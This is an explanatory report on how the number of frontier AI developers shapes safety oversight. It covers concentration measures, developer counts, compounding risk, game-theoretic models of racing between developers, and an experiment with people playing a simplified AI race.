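# How the number of frontier AI developers changes which safety oversight can work

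## What counts as a frontier developer and how many there are

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their models could help people attack computer networks or build weapons, and could act in ways nobody intended. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed several kinds of oversight: agreements among developers to slow down, control of the chips they need, licences, outside audits, and shared incident reports.

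Many of these proposals assume, often without stating it, that there are only a few developers, and they can fail when there are more. Suppose two companies agree to test every new model for six weeks before they use it. Each has one rival to watch, and one team of inspectors can visit both. With twenty companies, there are 190 pairs of rivals, the inspectors need ten times the staff, and a single company that refuses to join can win customers from the nineteen that wait.

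### Market structures and the effective number

A duopoly is a market with two suppliers. An oligopoly has a handful, few enough that each watches the others and reacts to them. A many-provider market has too many suppliers for any of them to track the rest. No fixed number separates an oligopoly from a many-provider market, because the difference depends on whether suppliers can still track one another.

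A simple count gives a large developer and a small one the same weight. Economists often use the effective number instead, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. For four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3. Four developers with equal shares would give 4, and the number falls towards 1 as one developer takes over the market.

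The result depends on what the shares measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) 0.62 million. These figures give an effective number of about 4.5, close to that of five equal firms. The margins of error are wide, however, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

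Measured by revenue, the field is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. If revenue were split equally within each group, the eight companies would have an effective number of only 2.4.

### Counts for late 2026

The strictest definition counts only the makers of the best models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of them holds the top score on any given day. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time.

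*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which treats a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This includes the leading developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Raschka measured how far behind each open-weight model was by the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

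With a one-year limit, there are roughly a dozen frontier developers. They are the five in Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, Amazon, and the six companies Epoch AI identified in a study of Chinese job postings: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Some of the twelve may fall outside the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap reached 14 months at its widest. The true number could also be higher, since Gul names fifteen Chinese companies with their own models and mentions dozens in all.

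A shorter limit makes the count unstable. A 90-day rule would have included Moonshot on November 4, when it published Kimi's parameters after a lag of 64 days, and excluded it a month later. The count also depends on the test used. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 lagged by an average of four months on its general index, but six to seven months on its index of cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, plausibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and noted that a Moonshot model rivalled American ones on key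 benchmarks ten weeks later. These two facts do not necessarily conflict, because the lag can differ from one test to another.

Lawmakers have mostly preferred a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review. Epoch AI has identified 33 models from 12 developers above the European threshold. Its list ends around mid-2025, so the number of developers in late 2026 is at least 12.

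Only seven of these twelve companies are also among the dozen within a year of the best. The compute list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco and France's Mistral but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, though Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 further models crossed the threshold. A compute threshold can therefore miss firms that train efficiently and are close to the frontier, and include heavy spenders that are not.

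A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed California's higher threshold by the start of 2027. Most developers train several models, so those 30 might come from ten developers or fewer.

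Some laws add a test of company size. The California Department of Technology's website defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned against thresholds based on company size alone, because they can exclude a small firm with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI.

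Unreleased models complicate every count based on test scores. Raschka compared only public models, and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader had kept a model private for six months before release, a follower that seemed three months behind would be nine months behind. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies share the true frontier. California's definition partly avoids this problem because it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model, whether or not they release it.

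### Why few firms lead and many follow

Economists expected roughly this pattern of three leaders and many developers behind them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, started from the costs. A developer must pay for computing power, data and scarce researchers before it sells anything. Adapting the finished model to a customer costs far less, and answering one more question costs very little. The average cost of an answer is therefore the training cost divided by the number of answers, plus the running cost per answer.

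If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, its average cost per answer is 11 cents over 10 billion answers and 1.1 cents over a trillion. A small rival that sold only 10 billion answers from an equally good model would need to charge ten times as much to break even. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They added that a single producer would have great power over prices.

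Costs have grown since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But some computing costs rise with the number of customers rather than staying fixed. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. This somewhat weakens the case for a natural monopoly, since a large firm saves nothing on the costs that rise with use.

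Feedback can strengthen a leader further. Conversations with users provide training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect minor in 2023. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, examines the risk that the market will tip towards one or a few firms. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of that paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a stronger loop in which a firm with better AI uses it to build the next generation faster, and so pulls further ahead. AI-assisted research is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month, but the gain in research speed could be much smaller.

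Other forces bring new firms in. Vipra and Korinek argued that the cost of matching an existing level of performance would not keep entrants out for long, and that far more engineers can build such systems than can improve on them. As they predicted, other firms caught up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by October 2024, according to INET, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original version. Training a model to a given level of performance also gets cheaper over time, and newcomers can build on open-weight models.

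Many entrants can fund their AI work from other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that, as Gul reports, soon ranked among the three most used on a large marketplace for AI models. Hardware is also available to entrants who can pay for it. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates that organizations other than frontier labs use most of the world's AI computing power.

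### What the number of developers leaves out

The number of frontier developers doesn't show how far ahead the leader is, which determines how much time a careful leader can spend on safety. In a market of three, a developer with a year's lead could stop for several months to fix a safety problem and still be first, but it couldn't if all three were releasing equally good models within weeks of each other.

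It also doesn't show how far the developers depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some developers also rent computing capacity from rivals, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX. There are fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article with somewhat older figures, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95 percent. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes those chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make the smallest ones.

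Each of these is a chokepoint, an input or intermediary that many developers need but only a few firms provide. A government that cannot inspect twenty developers may still be able to inspect three cloud companies. This dependence has limits. Epoch AI found that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia, but Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

The number of countries also matters. Every model at the very top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so one legislature could bind all the leaders. A one-year definition adds China, and the compute list adds France and Saudi Arabia. Two developers under two rival governments may be harder to oversee than five under one, because each government can treat the other's company as an outsider that its own rules do not reach.

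Many companies can operate frontier models even when few develop them. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an online essay, separates concentration of development from concentration of services and concentration of control. Moonshot alone trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, but any company with enough hardware can host it, alter it and remove its safeguards. For some risks, the count should include those companies too.

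### How risk adds up

Suppose that each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of a failure that harms everyone, such as the theft of a dangerous model, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all *n* developers avoid failure in a given year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is about 4 percent with two developers, 10 percent with five and 33 percent with twenty. To bring the total risk from twenty developers down to 4 percent, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 percent.

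When one developer's failure would harm everyone, the risk depends on the least careful developer. This is called weakest-link risk. If nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of failure and a tenth has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 27 percent. Halving the risk at all nine safer developers lowers the total to 24 percent, while halving it at the tenth alone lowers the total to 18 percent.

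The effective number is misleading here because small firms barely affect it. If two developers each have 45 percent of the market and ten others each have 1 percent, the effective number is 2.5. But if all twelve can build a dangerous model and each has the same 2 percent risk, the total risk is about 22 percent.

Failures are rarely fully independent. Developers may use the same chips, copy the same training method or overlook the same flaw. The table gives the chance of at least one failure when each developer's risk is still 2 percent, but part of that risk comes from a cause that affects them all at once.

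| Developers | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

In a large field, sharing makes a failure less likely but more damaging, because no unaffected developer remains to take over. Vipra and Korinek raise a similar concern about concentration, warning that a single flaw would affect the whole economy if it ran on only one or a few models.

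Some harms depend on total activity instead. The amount of AI-written fraud depends mainly on how much people use AI and how well developers block abuse. If twenty firms serve the customers that two served before, with equally good safeguards, the amount of fraud stays the same unless competition lowers prices and so increases use. The same reasoning can apply to the 2 percent example. If the danger comes from each risky experiment, and twenty developers divide up the experiments that two would have run, total risk does not rise.

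More developers can improve safety when one developer's success protects everyone. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, and would publish it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. But this assumes that each new developer adds to the total amount of research. If twenty developers split the budget of two, and each one's chance falls to 1 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent, slightly lower than with two.

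## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety effort

In the examples above, every developer had a 2 percent risk, however many rivals it had. In practice, rivals can influence how fast a developer works and how much it spends on safety. Their influence is strongest in a race, a competition in which arriving earlier raises a developer's expected reward, so time spent on safety puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

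Researchers have studied such races with game theory. They specify the players, each player's choices, and what each gains or loses, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. These models help identify the assumptions under which another rival does or does not add danger, but they do not forecast what real companies will do.

### Cutting precautions to get ahead

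*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ that represents its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The race ends when someone wins, so the losers' precautions have no effect.

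A developer receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a developer regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

The smaller µ is, the more tempting it is to cut precautions. If µ is 10, capabilities differ widely, and dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a developer's score, which rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, any developer can win by dropping its precautions while the others keep theirs.

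In the simplest case, nobody knows any developer's capability, including its own. Suppose that all *n* developers have the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is (ε/µ) × *se*. The cost is that its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have a probability of 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

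*s* = µ / (*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The number of developers enters only through the cost. With more rivals, a developer is less likely to be the one that builds the AI, so it has less to lose from planning to build a dangerous one.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ at 2 and enmity at 1. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

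| What each developer knows | 2 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable developer always wins, and it can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead of the second. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the top two developers are 0.67 apart on average in a field of two but 0.33 apart in a field of five, so the leader can take fewer precautions when it has more rivals.

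The table also illustrates the paper's finding that knowing more about capabilities tends to raise the risk. The risk is always lowest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two developers, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

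Adding developers lowers the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 percent for two developers and 1.3 percent for five. In this case, only developers with low capability take risks, and they are unlikely to win in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought that dividing developers into smaller groups would be useful only in very specific situations.

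Reducing enmity between developers can lower risk about as much as reducing their number. With public capabilities and a µ of 2, halving the enmity among five developers lowers the risk from 67 to 45 percent, close to the 42 percent for two developers with full enmity. Bova and colleagues analysed one way to reduce enmity, the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, developers pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner donated half, and all developers valued the donations as much as their own success, enmity would fall by half.

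These results depend on the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. That is reasonable for a race to build one AI that changes everything at once, but less so for the present market, where several developers release powerful models within weeks of each other and a careless loser can still cause harm.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls doom. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and doom harms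 every firm, whoever causes it.

If more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to lead to doom. In a hypothetical industry of 100 engineers, two firms with 50 engineers each might assign 60 percent of them to speed, leaving 40 engineers for safety. Ten firms with ten engineers each might assign 80 percent to speed, leaving only 20 for safety.

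The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race anyway because a catastrophe would affect them even if they stayed out, so they may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda explained in a research summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

To see how this can be rational, suppose that a firm values reaching AGI safely at 200, doom at −300, and a rival's safe success at 0. If the chance of doom is 50 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 100 − 150 = −50 on average, while letting a rival get there first at the same risk is worth −150. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but a firm that cannot stop its rivals is better off getting there first. In this example, the average value of reaching AGI first turns negative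 once the chance of doom passes 40 percent, so the critical number is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk that high.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar pressure between only two players, the United States and China. Both bypass safety measures because each fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage. Even two players can therefore race recklessly if they fear losing enough.

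The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. More resources always bring AGI closer. In a small field, they can also lower the risk of doom because, as Dziuda put it, firms then have room "to pursue both safety and new capability". Above the critical number, they raise the risk. A policy that cuts every developer's computing power could therefore make a crowded market safer but a small one more dangerous.

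Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this as a reason for companies to ask for regulation. A firm may want to slow down but fear losing to others, and an industry-wide rule would remove some of that pressure. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It does not prove that they are sincere, since a firm might also support rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

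The result about dividing resources fits the AI industry well if new developers take resources from existing ones by hiring from a limited group of researchers and buying from a limited supply of chips. It fits less well if they bring new money and get chips that nobody else would have used, because the industry's total resources then grow.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much danger a month of delay must prevent before a competing developer will accept it. The model assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power. It covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

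In Gan's model, each of *N* developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. More capability research shortens the takeoff period. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before the most capable models arrive, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the first effect is larger, so delay lowers the risk.

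A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them could have earned. Otherwise, each developer has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth Π, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving early helps a developer win the prize but does not guarantee it. The strength of this advantage is κ, about 7.5 percent per month in Gan's main scenario. At that rate, a developer with a one-year lead is 2.5 times as likely to win as a given rival. Against two rivals that are level with each other, the lead raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent.

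The hurdle for accepting delay follows from what a developer gains and loses by arriving one month earlier, when all developers are otherwise level.

1. It receives its reward sooner. Gan assumes that a month's wait lowers the value of a reward by *r*, or 0.25 percent.
2. It is more likely to win the prize. Its chance starts at 1/*N* and rises by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Let π be the prize's share of everything the industry can earn, Π/(Π + *NB*). Measured against the developer's expected reward, the gain is then κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
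3. It creates more danger. If every developer arrived a month earlier, the total hazard would rise by some amount *V*. One developer out of *N* adds only *V*/*N*.

The developer accepts the month of delay if the danger it avoids is at least as large as the two gains it gives up:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

In the term *Nr*, one *r* is ordinary impatience, which a single developer would also have. The remaining (*N* − 1)*r* comes from the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, which it therefore ignores. The term κ(*N* − 1)π comes from the contest for the prize. A common rule, which limits every developer at once, removes both the hazard externality and the contest. All developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and the hurdle is only *r*.

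For three developers, Gan's figures are 0.25 percent for impatience, 0.5 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for the contest, or about 8.3 percent in all. These are amounts of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, a month of delay must lower it to about 73 percent to meet this hurdle, and a competing developer would refuse a month that lowered it by less. Under a common rule, the same developers would accept a month of delay that lowered the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

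Adding developers raises the hurdle in Gan's main version because each developer has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. Each new developer also adds another business worth *B*, so the prize becomes a smaller share of what the industry can earn. This lowers the hurdle, but not by enough to offset the effect of having more rivals.

| | Hurdle, % per month | Research share of compute | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
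|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The research share rises much faster than the speed of progress, because research has diminishing returns in the model and four times the computing power only doubles the pace. With four developers, each uses almost nine times as large a share of its computing power for research as it would with two, but this only cuts the takeoff period by about half. The share is then at its maximum of 95 percent, since safety research takes the other 5 percent, so a fifth developer would change nothing in this version of the model.

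None of these numbers is an estimate of real risk. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing developers would use half their computing power for research, and chose κ to produce that result. The row for three developers therefore mostly repeats the inputs. The other rows show how the model's results change with the number of developers when the strength of the contest stays the same.

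The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for three developers is 1.7 percent per month, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 4 percent. The contest also matters less in this milder scenario, accounting for 44 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. Gan calculated these shares by removing the contest and the hazard externality in both possible orders and averaging the results.

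The main scenario no longer holds if the probability of disaster from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would then make three developers use more than half their computing power for research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5 to 10 percent. Gan expects a full-speed takeoff, which these estimates don't cover, to be more dangerous. But someone who accepted such a low figure even for a takeoff could not use this version of the model to argue that the contest drives the race.

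The prize can matter about as much as the number of rivals, as enmity can in the earlier model. If a head start counted for half as much, three developers would use only 8 percent of their computing power for research, and the risk would fall to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent for two developers in the original contest.

Gan's main version assumes that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is as dangerous with two developers as with twenty, so each new developer makes the others responsible for a smaller part of the danger. This isolates the effect on incentives but leaves out the additional accidents a new developer could cause.

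A second version gives each developer a fixed hazard of its own, equal to one-third of the industry's hazard in the three-developer case. Each developer then always takes the same share of its own danger into account, and the hurdle becomes

*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

With the same inputs, this comes to 7.5 percent per month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. With more than three developers, each uses less of its computing power for research because the prize shrinks relative to the rest of the industry.

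Total risk still rises as developers are added, because each developer slows down too little to offset the danger from the additional ones. Gan's figures imply that each of five developers would use between 25 and 50 percent of its computing power for research. Even at 25 percent, their combined risk would be 83 percent, compared with 75 percent for three developers that each use half. Gan found that total risk rose with every added developer from one to five, but did not prove that it must rise with other inputs.

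Each developer in the model also has a fixed safety effort and can choose only one constant pace. When Gan doubled the safety share to 10 percent for all three developers, they raised their research share from 50 to 59 percent, which cancelled some of the benefit. Developers that can watch each other and change pace may behave differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two evenly matched firms that both pause while their models are only slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle, but race once their models are far more capable than that.

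### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

A developer can also take risks by releasing a finished model before knowing whether it is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. A safe product earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which the firm pays only part of the cost. Private tests may miss a danger, but release reveals for certain whether a product is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it. Firms that enter together share the market equally, but a firm that enters first keeps more than half.

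Suppose that a safe product earns $100 million per period for a firm that is alone in the market, an unsafe one costs it $500 million, and the chance of an unsafe product is 20 percent. Immediate release then loses $20 million on average in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the two firms together would do best to wait, because they could learn whether the product is safe without the risk of releasing it.

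Each firm may still want to move first. If both products are safe and the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market, it earns $80 million in the second period instead of $50 million. The average value of this extra $30 million depends on how similar the products are. If their risks are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that both are safe, and the head start is worth $19 million on average. That is slightly less than the $20 million loss, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait. If both firms use the same technology and share all its flaws, the chance that both products are safe rises to 80 percent. The head start is then worth $24 million, and both firms release too early.

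Similar technology makes this race worse, because a firm with a safe product knows that its rival's product is probably safe too and so expects to have a rival to keep out of the market. This is true even though similar technology also makes it less likely that one firm will fail without the other.

Fear can start the race even when the risks are independent. A firm that expects its rival to release now expects to fall behind if it waits. Releasing at the same time avoids that disadvantage, worth $19 million, and costs the firm only $10 million on average because the two firms share the market and the losses. In this example, both firms waiting is an equilibrium and so is both releasing, but each firm is $10 million worse off when both release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

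The opposite problem can arise when private tests are poor and the technologies are alike, because each firm can then learn from the other's release. Suppose the first firm to release keeps only 60 percent of the market, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm that waits while its rival releases has an 80 percent chance of learning that the products are safe and then earning 40 percent of the market. Waiting is therefore worth an expected $32 million, compared with $30 million if both firms release at the same time. Each firm would prefer the other to go first. In some cases, one or both firms delay release even though their joint profit would be highest if both released early.

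In the model, both firms release too early when the chance of an unsafe product is moderate. At higher risk, they wait too long for each other. At very high risk, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference.

In this model, waiting too long to release lowers the firms' joint profit but doesn't necessarily harm the public. When a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best for the public if neither firm releases in the first period.

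Choi and colleagues found that even a monopolist releases a product at the right time only if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. If it receives half the benefits of a safe product but pays only a tenth of the damage from an unsafe one, it releases when the risk is too high for society. The model does not cover three or more firms. A larger field would give each firm more releases to learn from, but also more rivals that might release first.

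### Why the models disagree about larger fields

In all of these models, adding a second developer increases the danger, because a single developer has no competitor to overtake and no other developer to bear part of the danger it creates. The models differ on the effect of going from two developers to three or more.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two is usually the worst number of competitors. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger and improves the player's chance of winning, but if any player goes beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In the model Polborn later co-wrote, by contrast, dividing resources among more firms increases the danger.

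The risk depends only on the least restrained player. Anyone more careful gives up strength without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint. A player considering being slightly less restrained weighs its better chance of winning against the added danger. When all players are equal, the gain in its chance of winning is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This is 0 for one player, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls after two because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

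As the number of players grows, a player's expected loss from a catastrophe shrinks less than its gain from taking risks. In a catastrophe, it loses its chance of the prize, which is smaller with more rivals, and its own survival, which is worth the same however many rivals it has. Players therefore become more careful as their number grows, as long as the prize is small enough. Polborn's formula implies that two is the worst number only if winning is worth less to a player than avoiding a catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times as much as avoiding one, three players are more reckless than two.

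The reckless player who most wants to win determines how much risk everyone takes. Polborn holds that player's preferences fixed while adding others, but a larger field is more likely to include someone who wants to win even more. Suppose the more eager of two players values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. Adding three players then reduces the temptation to take risks by about a third, but the reduction disappears if one of them values winning about 50 percent more than the more eager of the original two.

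Much of the disagreement comes from what each model keeps the same as developers join.

| Model | What stays the same | Effect of going beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each developer's range of capability | Risk rises in most cases |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Risk rises |
| Gan, main version | Each developer's computing power, and the industry's total hazard at a given research share | Each developer races harder, up to a maximum, and risk rises |
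| Gan, second version | Each developer's computing power and its own hazard | Each developer slows down beyond three, but total risk rises in the cases tested |
| Polborn | One danger limit for everyone | Risk falls if the prize is small enough |

Polborn's result holds only if all developers share the danger completely. If two players are at the same level and have not crossed the limit, eighteen more at that level cannot cross it either. This resembles the case in the earlier table where twenty developers with fully shared risk are no more likely to fail than two. That assumption may fit a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, but it does not fit model theft, because each new developer is another target for thieves. For such separate dangers, Gan's second version is closer to the truth, and greater caution at each developer may not offset the larger number of developers.

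The evidence on whether new developers add resources to the field is mixed. Meituan did, because it built its model with Chinese chips and income from food delivery. But most developers depend on chips from Nvidia and TSMC, and when those are scarce, one developer's purchases leave fewer for the others. More developers could therefore raise the industry's total spending while dividing its most limited input, chips, among more firms.

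Another weakness is that most of these results compare developers with equal prospects, while the real field has a few leaders and many followers. Gan's contest can give a rough idea of how much pressure a follower puts on the leaders. If three developers were level and a fourth were seven months behind (the average lag of Chinese models since 2023), the fourth would have a 16 percent chance of winning the prize and each leader would have a 28 percent chance. If all four were level, each would have a 25 percent chance. The follower would therefore put more than half as much pressure on the leaders as an equal rival would.

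The same calculation gives an implausible answer for a large field. Ten followers, each seven months behind, would together have a two-in-three chance of beating the three leaders to commercial leadership. The formula adds a separate chance of success for each developer, even if it uses the same methods and chips as the other followers. Gan reported results for no more than five developers. A model that is reasonable for two or a few developers can exaggerate the pressure in a market with many.

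## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

In all the racing models, a second developer adds danger, but the effect of adding more differs from model to model. Real frontier developers provide little evidence, because there are few of them and their record is short. Researchers have instead watched people and language models play simplified races, and economists have studied how competition affected safety in banking and aviation.

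### People playing developers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment completed by 340 people, who were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company that had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

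The winner, but not the loser, could also lose everything it had earned in the race if it had taken unsafe steps. The chance of this setback was the share of its steps that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players always choose safe steps, each earns 59 points. If one player takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize and has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so their expected earnings rise to 99 points. But if both always choose unsafe steps, they tie again, and each has expected earnings of less than 7 points.

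After the first round, participants chose unsafe steps 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, participants were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would take an unsafe step. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe step were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one, equivalent, for example, to a rise in probability from 50 to 70 percent. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe steps, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely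 statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After taking an unsafe step themselves, players were somewhat more likely to take another if they were further ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the patterns.

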